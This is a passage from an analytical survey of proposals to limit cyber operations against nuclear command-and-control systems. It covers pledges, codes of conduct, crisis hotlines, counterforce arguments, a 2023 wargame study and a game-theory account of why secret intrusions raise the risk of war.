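Perkovich and colleagues had considered a similar pledge for satellites that NC3 depends on. It could cover cyber operations alone or every kind of attack. It could also ban spoofing, which feeds a receiver false signals, but allow jamming, which drowns out the real ones. Spoofing might be singled out because false data could cause a false alarm, although operators who suddenly lost their warning data might panic too.

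Cleobury and Mennesson leave the form of their pledge open. One government could make it alone, or two or three could make it together, perhaps after a summit and as part of a larger set of announcements. The United States could go first, as it did in 2022 when it announced that it would stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Russia might then join, and perhaps China. The five recognised nuclear powers could also take up the subject and seek a supporting resolution from the UN Security Council.

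Cleobury and Mennesson hope a political pledge could bridge an old division over space security. China and Russia have promoted a treaty against weapons in space since 2008, while the United States has preferred voluntary norms. Because a political pledge is a voluntary norm, China and Russia would be accepting the American approach and would probably want something in return.

China has a particular reason to object. All three countries would make the same promise, but the United States has the most extensive NC3 infrastructure and would therefore get the most protection. China would give up the ability to threaten something its rival depends on heavily. Cleobury and Mennesson think Beijing would probably join only as part of a package, which might include promises of responsible behaviour in space, limits on testing anti-satellite weapons, and confidence-building measures on NC3 cybersecurity.

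The limits on testing in that package are not an obvious concession to China, since they would restrict Chinese forces too. The cybersecurity measures look more promising. Chinese participants in the Carnegie–Shanghai study wanted American hackers kept out of China's core command systems. An American commitment on those systems in exchange for a Chinese one on satellites would give each country something it values, but it would also require Washington to accept the restraint that the American experts rejected in 2021.

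The two proposals differ on how hard it would be to define what the pledge protects. Perkovich and colleagues thought a commitment on satellites would spare governments from drawing the boundaries of NC3 or explaining what a dual-use system was for. Cleobury and Mennesson expect definition to be difficult because many NC3 satellites are not officially identified as such, or even formally registered. Perkovich and colleagues' earlier view seems right only if the pledge covers every satellite of a recognisable type, such as all missile-warning satellites, whatever else they do. A pledge limited to "NC3 satellites" would require governments to define the term or list the satellites.

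Cleobury and Mennesson expect at most a short declaration in the near future, by one or two governments, that the threat is serious, which would give diplomats a reason to discuss it. They think the UN talks on cybersecurity might be the best official forum for these discussions, because the nuclear and space bodies are deadlocked, but that unofficial dialogue is even more realistic.

### A code for every nuclear-armed state

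Crawford proposes a code of conduct for all nuclear-armed states. It covers how a state runs its own NC3 as well as what it may do to another state's. She first published the code in 2025 and reissued it in March 2026.

The first six of the code's 15 rules restate existing law, so a government that rejected the code would still be bound by them. States must not threaten or use nuclear force in breach of the UN Charter. In war they must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and respect neutral countries. They must train nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict and make sure operators know their duty to refuse a manifestly illegal order. Crawford derives these rules from the Charter, the law of armed conflict and international criminal law, and adds that a state is responsible for the wrongful acts of anyone who acts on its behalf.

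The other nine rules are recommendations, which she bases on the known practice of nuclear states. Governments should:

- require at least two people to agree to any launch;
- keep nuclear weapons away from high command posts and warning sensors;
- give NC3 its own communications, separate from those of conventional forces;
- set up secure hotlines with other nuclear-armed states;
- refrain from attacking a nuclear-armed state's high command or interfering with its national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors with which it monitors others;
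- refrain from targeting NC3 in reprisal or as a countermeasure, which in law means an otherwise illegal act that answers another state's wrongdoing;
- avoid sharing essential NC3 technology more widely than necessary;
- keep the decision to launch out of the hands of artificial intelligence;
- create a body to monitor compliance.

Only two of these rules restrict operations against another country's command systems, and neither mentions espionage. Read literally, they also would not cover a first cyberattack on, for example, a communications link to missile crews, because it would be neither an attack on the high command nor a response to an earlier action. Their advantage over NTI's pledge is that they are written for armed conflict, which the pledge does not clearly cover.

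Crawford's code would be non-binding, like its model, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002. The 144 states that subscribe to the Hague Code promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance and to publish a yearly declaration of their policies. Five of them are nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. Crawford considers their participation a strong reason to think most nuclear powers could accept a code on NC3.

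The comparison is encouraging only up to a point. China, which matters most to the other two proposals, is not among the five. The Hague Code also mainly concerns launches, which other countries can often detect, whereas much of NC3 is invisible from outside. Some recommendations would require more of a government than a promise to stay out of foreign networks. The United States would have to end the President's sole authority to order nuclear use, and separate communications would conflict with its current plans. American defence officials have said their new joint command network will be "intertwined" with NC3, as Perkovich and colleagues noted.

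The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it bars | Whom it binds | What each party must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core NC3 commitment (Perkovich and colleagues) | Cyber intrusion, including espionage, into core systems, perhaps only in peacetime | United States and China | A general description, a list, or nothing until it finds an intruder |
| Satellite pledge (Cleobury and Mennesson) | "Targeting" NC3 satellites, a term they do not define | United States, Russia and China, or whichever of them join | Possibly which satellites serve NC3 |
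| Code of conduct (Crawford) | Attacks on high command, interference with national technical means, and reprisals against NC3 | All nuclear-armed states, by political promise | Little at first, since doctrine may stay classified; more if the monitoring body is to work |
| Joint statement (Kier and colleagues) | Operations against nuclear or dual-use command systems without a top leader's approval | The five recognised nuclear powers | Nothing about the systems themselves |

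The commitment on core NC3 would restrict cyber operations the most, and American experts rejected it. The joint statement would be the easiest to sign because it would not prohibit any cyber operations.

### More time before a launch

Kier and colleagues also proposed a change to the "launch under attack" posture that would reduce the danger from a cyberattack without restricting cyber operations. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so the United States and Russia have procedures for launching them before incoming warheads arrive. This leaves leaders almost no time to check a warning. Digital equipment creates new sources of false alarms, and a leader who already suspects an intruder in the network may be too ready to believe one.

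Under the alternative, "decide under attack", the president would still choose a response before the warheads were due to land, but could order the forces to carry it out only after a detonation had confirmed that the attack was real. If the alarm was false, the president would have time to cancel the order.

Without launch under attack, some silo-based missiles might be lost before they could be fired. Kier and colleagues consider this risk acceptable, since Russia has many warheads on mobile launchers and the United States has submarines that are very hard to find. In their view, the case against launch under attack was already getting stronger, and the growing cyber risk makes it decisive. They recommended that the two countries make the change together, though either could do so alone, and neither would need China's agreement.

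They pay less attention to a difficulty with NC3 itself. Waiting for a detonation means relying on the command network to work afterwards, or on crews who already hold a delayed order that the president can cancel. A government that feared hackers had compromised its network might be reluctant to depend on it for longer, and would probably accept the change more easily once it had more confidence in its communications.

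### Will anyone answer?

Several of these proposals assume that rivals could talk in a crisis. A government that found an intruder in its core NC3, for example, would need some way to contact the suspected state. Crawford explicitly recommends hotlines, and Perkovich and colleagues thought that the existing line between the American and Chinese defence ministries seemed well suited to cyber problems affecting NC3.

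In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on that line, but Wei declined to talk. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, dates the hotline's suspension to August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. If that date is right, Beijing had already closed the line in protest when Austin called.

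The line is slow even when it is open. The 2008 agreement that created it gives each capital 48 hours or more to answer the other's request for a call or video conference, though officials may talk sooner. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing followed. A former Pentagon adviser recalled that when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in 2009, the phone "just rang", and the two sides spoke about a day later.

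In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, the China specialist Carla Freeman and her co-author Alison McFarland (2026) see a pattern in this. They recount that in 1999 President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's calls for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. During Pelosi's visit, neither Austin nor the top American general could reach his counterpart. Yet Beijing has repeatedly been willing to negotiate new channels after a crisis, which suggests to them that it values the negotiations as diplomacy more than it values the channels in an emergency.

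They give several reasons. Chinese leaders think that hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might spoil. The weaker side may have less to gain from openness. Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot speak for the government until those leaders agree on a position, which may take days. Contact with a foreign government could also expose these officials to accusations of foreign influence.

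The last reason is the most troubling for NC3. Even if Beijing changed its mind about American motives, it could still be unable to answer quickly, and officers who have lost a warning satellite might have only minutes.

The defence line had one important success in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not planning to provoke a crisis with China before the election. Freeman and McFarland think Beijing took this call because it feared American military action was imminent, whereas in 2023 it saw no comparable emergency. Unofficial contacts had also passed China's fears on to the Pentagon.

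If they are right, the line might work better in some nuclear emergencies than in others. Chinese leaders who found malware in their own command network during a confrontation would have a strong reason to want American reassurance. If the Americans found malware in theirs, Beijing might not see an emergency until it learned how alarmed they were, which would require taking the call. One successful call is weak evidence, but it suggests that refusal is not inevitable.

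Other observers are similarly divided. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, published a warning in 2022 that another hotline would give false hope, because Beijing does not share Washington's aims for it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that Beijing sees some benefits, including safety, a way to signal its intentions and a reputation as a responsible power. American officials remain more hopeful, and one at the Department of War said in July 2026 that military exchanges with China "serve as a credible channel for crisis prevention".

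The two militaries are now working on another agreement. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they committed to signing a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their working group on the subject held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November, which Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes as an in-depth exchange on avoiding miscalculation. The Pentagon's account, relayed by UA.News, mentions ways to exchange information promptly but no specific agreement. Experts from both countries have also suggested a separate military hotline for AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*), though a new line would not by itself give a Chinese duty officer permission to answer.

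Freeman and McFarland would keep negotiating such agreements but rely less on them. They recommend quiet, regular meetings like those Washington and Beijing held from the 1950s until 1971, a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay in post across administrations, and continued unofficial dialogue. They also take up an idea from Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-only hotline. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was also text-only, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before responding. Ruhl's version would let the recipient confirm receipt of a message without formally replying.

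That feature would be more useful for handling an intrusion into NC3 than a telephone call between ministers. A Chinese or American officer could acknowledge a warning about malware without admitting anything, and the government responsible could withdraw its software without discussing it. The victim would at least know that its warning had been received, though it could not be sure whether the intruder had left anything else behind.

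## The case against a norm: military advantage, intelligence and unequal burdens

The American experts who rejected a commitment on core NC3 in the Carnegie–Shanghai study wanted to keep cyber options for limiting China's ability to escalate a war. Several American writers defend attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces on broader grounds. Many other sceptics of a norm do not favour such operations but predict that governments will keep preparing them regardless of any promises, and some think the preparations make war more likely.

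### Limiting the damage if war comes

One purpose of counterforce is damage limitation, in which a government that expects a nuclear attack acts first so that fewer of the enemy's weapons reach its territory. Disrupting the enemy's command network is an attractive method because crews who receive no valid order may never launch. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that an attacker could weaken a whole arsenal this way without destroying each weapon. They add that once deterrence has failed, the alternative of striking cities seems "militarily useless and morally odious".

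Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, are the clearest advocates of counterforce. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) urged the United States to improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its nuclear arsenal. They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief on their article. Better sensors have also made mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Elsewhere Lieber and Press argue that highly accurate nuclear strikes could cause almost no fallout and so kill far fewer people.

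They expect strong counterforce to discourage enemies from starting or escalating a conventional war, and to protect Americans and their allies if nuclear war begins anyway. They concede that it may provoke arms races, but they think these are nearly inevitable because the sensors and precision weapons that modern armed forces want for conventional war can also threaten nuclear forces. The brief lists cyber operations among the technologies that add to the attacker's advantage, without singling out command networks. Later, in 2023, they suggested a doctrine that goes beyond counterforce and includes proportional responses to smaller nuclear attacks, according to NSI's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023).

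American strategy still includes damage limitation, and the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, lists this among the main differences between the strategies of the United States, Russia and China. Gartzke and Lindsay expect operations against NC3 to be almost irresistible to any state that thinks it can hide them. They infer American interest in such operations partly from Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The programme reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to Soviet forces. War on the Rocks published a similar prediction, on the grounds that American campaigns usually open with strikes that blind the enemy's command system and that cyber operations are well suited to this.

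The argument is most persuasive for a small arsenal. North Korea has few nuclear weapons, so disabling some of them would remove a large part of the threat. The Pentagon has explored ways to stop such a country's missiles before they take off, an approach called "left of launch". Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, cites press reports of an American operation to make North Korean missile tests fail. Lindsay thinks the episode shows how such methods might help in a war, but he also considers them very difficult. An American pledge with Russia or China would still allow such operations against North Korea. But as Klare notes, Russia and China can assume that the United States is looking for the same weaknesses in their launch systems.

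Saving lives in a war is a good reason to keep a capability only if the capability does not make the war much more likely. If an operation would prevent a fraction *r* of the deaths in a nuclear war, it would save lives on average only if preparing it multiplied the probability of war by less than 1/(1 − *r*). An operation that halved the deaths would save lives on average unless preparing it at least doubled the chance of war. One that prevented a tenth of the deaths would do net harm if preparing it raised the chance by more than about 11 percent, such as from 1 percent to 1.12 percent.

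*r* might be large against North Korea, but it would probably be small against Russia, which could retaliate with many surviving missiles. Nobody has reliable figures for either quantity, and the calculation counts only deaths. But it suggests that the damage-limitation argument is weakest for the larger nuclear powers, the ones most of the proposed norms would bind.

Lieber and Press would dispute one assumption here, since they think counterforce can deter war. That may be true of accurate missiles, which an enemy knows about. Malware seems much less likely to deter anyone, because a government has to keep it secret.

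In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton objects to counterforce as such, arguing that aiming at rivals' nuclear forces contributes to the dangers of escalation, arms racing and proliferation that the United States faces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, answers that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation programme. That expansion could still be a response to earlier American programmes, since Chinese specialists were worrying about American missile defences as early as the 1980s.

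U.S. war plans already include attacking nuclear command posts with other weapons, such as missiles, so it is not obvious why hacking them should be taboo. In *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, Farrell and Glaser (2017) consider a norm against such hacking infeasible. They use "norm" to mean a standard that people follow because breaking it seems wrong in itself. For one to take hold, they argue, people would have to regard cyber operations against nuclear command as clearly more dangerous than other weapons aimed at the same targets, and they see at most a difference of degree. They think a negotiated agreement has better prospects.

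Farrell and Glaser may underrate one difference between hacking and bombing. A missile aimed at a bunker can stay in its silo until war begins, while malware usually has to be placed in the bunker's network long before then. The target can therefore find the malware on its own equipment in peacetime, which gives governments a reason to treat hacking and bombing differently.

### What a spy could learn

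Some intruders may have no plans to attack. Lindsay describes a state that probes a rival's NC3 only to confirm that the rival has a working deterrent, which would usually be stabilising. Access to the network might also give warning of an attack. Satellites can show that missiles have moved, but command traffic might reveal whether the movement was an exercise. During a confrontation, evidence that a rival had issued no unusual orders could be among the most valuable intelligence a government had.

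Another, less comforting reason to keep spying is to preserve the option of disrupting a rival's launch orders in wartime. According to Lindsay, disrupting a rival's NC3 would take long reconnaissance, software made for that particular system, rehearsals, and some understanding of how the people in it would react. A government could not begin all this in the middle of a crisis, so one that wants the option must oppose a ban on peacetime espionage, even if the intelligence has no other use.

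Supporters of a norm can reply that such intelligence can encourage attack as well as reassure. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that private knowledge that improves a country's prospects in war also increases its incentive to use force. A government might enter a network to check that a rival was not preparing to attack, and discover that it could stop the rival's retaliation.

A country being spied on may also rely on secrecy to protect its nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist, apparently Li Bin, explains that China long protected its small arsenal by refusing to disclose its size. An enemy that did not know how many weapons China had could not be confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this "quantitative ambiguity" was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile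 missiles and submarines. These also depend on concealment, so an American spy who located them would remove much of their protection, whatever the purpose of the spying.

Espionage is therefore easier to justify when it seeks information about a rival's intentions than when it seeks the location of its weapons. But an intruder cannot prove that it is collecting only information about intentions. Farrell and Glaser conclude that an agreement against attacks on nuclear command would almost certainly have to cover intelligence gathering too. They think a state might accept the loss of that intelligence, but only if its rival did the same.

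### A weapon that governments cannot show

Governments can reveal much about their nuclear weapons without making them less effective. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. Knowing about the missiles gave the United States little protection, since one that got through could destroy a city. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the Cold War peaceful, because each side could see roughly how destructive a war would be.

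Access to an enemy's network is hard to use as a threat. A government that describes its access convincingly shows the enemy what to repair, but if it stays vague, the enemy can't tell the threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem". They note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the weaknesses it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

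This complicates any exchange of concessions. Two governments can each agree to scrap 100 missiles and count what is left. But a government that offered to give up its access to a rival's NC3 would have to either ask the rival to trust that the access existed or prove it and lose the access during the negotiation.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, find similar obstacles to limits on cyber weapons in general. Arms control requires each side to know roughly how strong the other is, but nobody can usefully count software that its owner can copy or rewrite. A tool made for one network may also be worthless against another. Even if inspectors could catch a violation, they might catch it too late for a penalty to deter much, and it would be hard to choose a proportionate penalty for purely virtual damage.

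Borghard and Lonergan, then at the US Army Cyber Institute, explain why such agreements do not exist. They do not recommend operations against NC3, and they think rivals could still cooperate through confidence-building measures. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, was also open to something less than a treaty. According to Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), he thought states might protect certain civilian targets and negotiate "rough rules of the road".

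A rule like Danzig's, which protects certain targets, does not require anyone to count weapons. Under the agreement that Farrell and Glaser want governments to explore, each state would search its own command network for intruders. It would have time to search because an attacker would have to begin preparing in peacetime. A state that found even one serious intrusion would probably end its own restraint, and that prospect might deter the other side. Choosing a penalty would also be simpler, because the victim could respond by resuming the activity it had given up.

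Gartzke and Lindsay are less hopeful. They think the United States would benefit from keeping other states away from such capabilities but would still have strong incentives to prepare its own in case deterrence failed.

Yet their account of secrecy also provides one of the best arguments for restraint. In a crisis, a state that has secretly disabled much of its rival's NC3 sees little reason to back down. The rival, believing that its deterrent still works, sees little reason to do so either. The first state could correct the misunderstanding by revealing what it has done, but the rival might then undo it. The two governments may end up at war even though neither has behaved irrationally and both would have compromised if they had known the same facts.

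As in Danzig's argument, the attacker only has to believe that the operation worked. The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also raises this problem of misplaced certainty. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore regard the hidden capability as a terrible dilemma for the stronger state, because it might limit the damage of a war with North Korea but also makes that war more likely. They want the president and the secretary of defense to understand and authorise every operation against NC3. This requirement is close to the approval rule several supporters of a norm have proposed, and it would not require the United States to disclose or trade anything.

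### Threats in place of promises

A government can also try to protect its NC3 by threatening to punish anyone who attacks it, as the first Trump administration did in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The Obama administration's 2010 review had promised to keep reducing the role of nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks, and had not named cyberattacks among those that might justify a nuclear response. The 2018 review called for giving the president a range of nuclear options for responding to attacks on American NC3, including cyberattacks, according to Klare. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, objected that using nuclear deterrence against cyberattacks in general "does not make any sense".

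Threatening to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons appeals to governments that distrust their rivals because it requires no agreement from them. The policy also has some logic, since few things matter more to a nuclear-armed state than the ability to retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay think that threats of military retaliation are not credible against minor, everyday intrusions but may limit how destructive cyberattacks become. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which rules out an explicit threat to answer a cyberattack with them. Jiang (2025) reports in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that some Chinese experts also believe the no-first-use pledge makes NC3 simpler and gives leaders more time.

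A threat deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to be identified. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which studies defence questions for the US government, advises planners to assume that they will not be able to attribute such attacks immediately and that an aggressor may stay anonymous throughout a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay are less worried, because a crisis between two nuclear powers greatly reduces the number of plausible suspects. But having fewer suspects may make it easier to frame one of them, and Gartzke and Lindsay warn that the consequences could be severe if a third party planted evidence to incriminate one of the two powers.

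Threats also do little to deter an intruder who expects never to be found, and Gartzke and Lindsay fear hidden operations most. Threats don't help a victim that cannot tell espionage from preparation for an attack, either. The victim may start a war over espionage if it treats every intruder as an attacker, but it may lose the means to respond if it waits for damage.

Farrell and Glaser argue that by reserving the right to answer a cyberattack with other kinds of force, the United States gives other countries some justification for doing the same. They ask whether Washington would have accepted an Iranian military strike on American territory as a reasonable answer to Stuxnet. They were writing about conventional force, but a precedent for nuclear retaliation would be worse for a country that also wants to operate inside other states' NC3.

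A government can threaten others and also restrain itself. Rivals are less likely to misjudge each other in a war if they share an understanding of which actions count as serious escalation. Farrell and Glaser, borrowing from the strategist Thomas Schelling, call such shared lines "focal points", and the division between nuclear and conventional weapons is the clearest example. A government that promised to stay out of nuclear command networks would help establish such a line around them, and others would more easily understand its threat to punish anyone who crossed it. The threat would be less effective if the government crossed the line itself.

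### Who would give up more

Chinese specialists point to a military imbalance that a rule on cyber operations would leave mostly in place. The United States has many more nuclear weapons than China, and according to Brookings it is trying to improve its tracking of Chinese submarines and mobile missiles. Missile defence worries them most, because an American first strike could destroy most of China's arsenal and a small number of interceptors might then stop the few surviving missiles. They see the Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump announced in 2025, as a public abandonment of strategic stability.

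Cyber operations could make this worse for China. If American hackers delayed the launch order, more Chinese missiles would still be on the ground when the strike arrived, and the interceptors would have fewer to stop. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists worry about American plans to disable missiles before launch and about "persistent engagement", the American policy of continually confronting adversaries in cyberspace. According to the Cato Institute, US Cyber Command's strategy aims to keep American superiority there. In 2018 the Trump administration made the policy easier to carry out. According to Klare, it replaced an Obama-era rule that required presidential approval for cyber operations with significant consequences, and allowed commanders to launch some attacks under conditions approved in advance.

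From this position, an equal promise can look like a bad trade, as the satellite pledge can. China would give up a possible way to offset American strength, while the United States kept its larger arsenal, its interceptors and its submarine-hunting forces. But neither Jiang nor the Brookings piece claims that equal cyber rules would preserve American superiority. The Brookings piece calls restraint that prevents an inadvertent launch "a shared interest". Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to explore commitments not to attack certain systems within each other's NC3, and objects less to new technology than to the "unilateralism of specific countries".

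Lieber and Press's work suggests why a cyber rule might suit the weaker side better than ordinary arms control. Cuts in nuclear weapons leave an attacker fewer targets, while sensors, interceptors and other non-nuclear means of attacking them keep improving. Lieber and Press therefore expect countries that are behind in these technologies to resist such cuts. A ban on entering NC3 would instead restrict one means of attack and leave the number of weapons unchanged. Gartzke and Lindsay judged in 2016 that the United States was more likely than other countries to carry out such an intrusion successfully. If so, a ban that both sides obeyed would take more military options away from Washington and give Beijing more protection. This fits the Carnegie–Shanghai study, where the Chinese participants generally welcomed a commitment on core NC3 and the Americans did not.

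Some Americans believe that cyber norms favour the other side. The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, an opinion column about cyber norms in general, repeats an old saying that countries do not want arms control when relations are bad and do not need it when relations are good. This saying fits the Cold War poorly. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the superpowers made arms control agreements then because they feared instability and escalation in a crisis.

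The Chinese concern is harder to dismiss when it is about trust. According to the Brookings account, China showed American nuclear scientists its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s. The United States had indicated that it would invite Chinese scientists to its Nevada test site, but later refused. Chinese organisers of later exchanges still worried that Washington would back out again. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said it had evidence of long-running American cyberattacks on China's national time service.

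Equal rules could also favour the side that is better at catching violations. Borghard and Lonergan note that states differ in their ability to attribute cyber operations, and Gartzke and Lindsay expect the stronger cyber power to be better at detecting intruders. If the United States has that advantage, China could be less able to tell whether the other side was complying, even though both had made the same promise.

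## Does intrusion into nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely?

An intruder in a nuclear command network could make war more likely in two ways. The government that finds the intruder might panic, as NTI's group feared. Or the intrusion might go undetected and make the government behind it too bold, as Gartzke and Lindsay worry. The difference matters for the design of a norm, because hotlines and explanations might calm a frightened victim but would do little about an overconfident government that has no wish to explain its intrusion.

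Real cases are too few and too secret to show which danger is greater, so researchers have mostly studied the question through wargames and theory.

### What 115 teams did with a way in

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 paper by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports the main experiment. Over two years, the researchers ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and about 71 percent were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 percent had nuclear expertise and 15 percent cyber expertise.

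Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional country. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in a border region, declared the region its own and threatened to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and each player then answered a survey.

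The researchers randomly assigned each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into the neighbour's NC3. Others had a "vulnerability", which gave the neighbour a way into theirs. The rest had both or neither. According to the briefing, an attack through the exploit would probably succeed and would cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. The attack would be fairly covert, but the neighbour might eventually trace it. The briefing described the vulnerability in nearly the same words.

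If fear of a hacked network drives governments to strike first, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons. The results point the other way:

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used exploit, first scenario | Used exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
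| Vulnerability only | 28% | none supplied | none supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none supplied | none supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about ten teams (9 percent) did, and all of them had an exploit. Ten is a small number, but if about half of all teams had an exploit and exploits made no difference, the chance that all ten would have one is roughly one in a thousand. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams and could easily be luck, as could the differences in nuclear alerts in the first scenario.

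The most common reason teams gave for using the exploit was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch. Many also thought hacking was less escalatory than bombing, but teams often used the exploit alongside bombing. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce in their plans. Twenty of them relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and only four planned such attacks without it.

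Players also trusted the exploit more than the briefing justified. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their second plan. Some vulnerable teams planned to repair their own network, although according to the briefing nobody knew how. Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear.

Vulnerability mostly made players more careful. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that it had led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

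Many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command system. Under such orders, a hacker who meant only to delay a launch could cause one, and so could an officer who mistook a technical fault for hacking.

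The game also roughly tests whether mutual vulnerability restrains teams. In the first scenario, a mild crisis, teams that could suffer the same attack used their exploit about half as often as teams that could not. In the second, a severe crisis, they used it slightly more often, and some explained that they had to act because their own network might fail. Fear of a response in kind seems to have restrained teams only in the mild crisis.

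### What the game leaves out

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit better than a real one would probably be. If even a near-perfect tool had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker tools would not matter either. Teams facing such a serious threat to their NC3 still did not strike first, which strengthens the finding about vulnerability. The finding about exploits is weaker, because real leaders with a less reliable tool might be less confident than the teams were.

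The vulnerability was also unusual in that it threatened to stop all launches at once, which may have persuaded some teams that using nuclear weapons was impossible. A government losing its network piece by piece might feel more pressure to launch while it still could.

The game had no live opponent, so no team suffered retaliation or lost its own warning systems. The two countries were equally strong, which makes the results hard to apply to the United States and North Korea. The vulnerable teams learned of their weakness from an intelligence report that explained what the neighbour could do. No team had to guess the purpose of unexplained software found in its network, so the game did not test whether governments mistake spying for an attack.

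*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) reviews the research on both sides of the question. It cites the 2023 study but mentions no attempt by other researchers to repeat it.

### Why a secret advantage is dangerous

The behaviour of the teams with exploits fits the bargaining argument that Gartzke and Lindsay made several years earlier. They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but would rather back down itself than fight. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, starts from the same game and formalises their ideas.

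An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. If one side stands firm and its rival backs down, the first gains 10 points and the rival loses 10. If both back down, neither gains or loses. If both stand firm, there is a nuclear war and each loses 100.

Neither side knows what the other will do. In equilibrium, each stands firm 10 percent of the time, because standing firm and backing down then both give an average loss of one point. War happens only when both stand firm, so its probability is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

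Now suppose one side secretly disables the other's NC3 and expects to lose only 5 points in a war. Standing firm is then its better choice whatever the rival does, so it always stands firm. The rival doesn't know this and still stands firm 10 percent of the time. The probability of war therefore rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

If the rival knew about the intrusion but could not repair the damage, it would always back down and there would be no war. If it could also repair the damage, the probability of war would return to 1 percent. The danger therefore comes from the secrecy as well as the advantage. With other payoffs the increase might be larger or smaller, but the intruder would still be bolder and its rival would have no reason to be more careful.

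Gartzke and Lindsay apply similar reasoning to intrusions that the target detects, and to false alarms:

| What the target detects | If its network is compromised | If its network is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War becomes more likely, because the two sides disagree about who is stronger | Deterrence holds |
| An intrusion it cannot repair | The intruder can demand concessions, or the target may launch before it loses the ability | The rival can bluff its way to concessions, or the target may launch |
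| An intrusion it believes it has repaired | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

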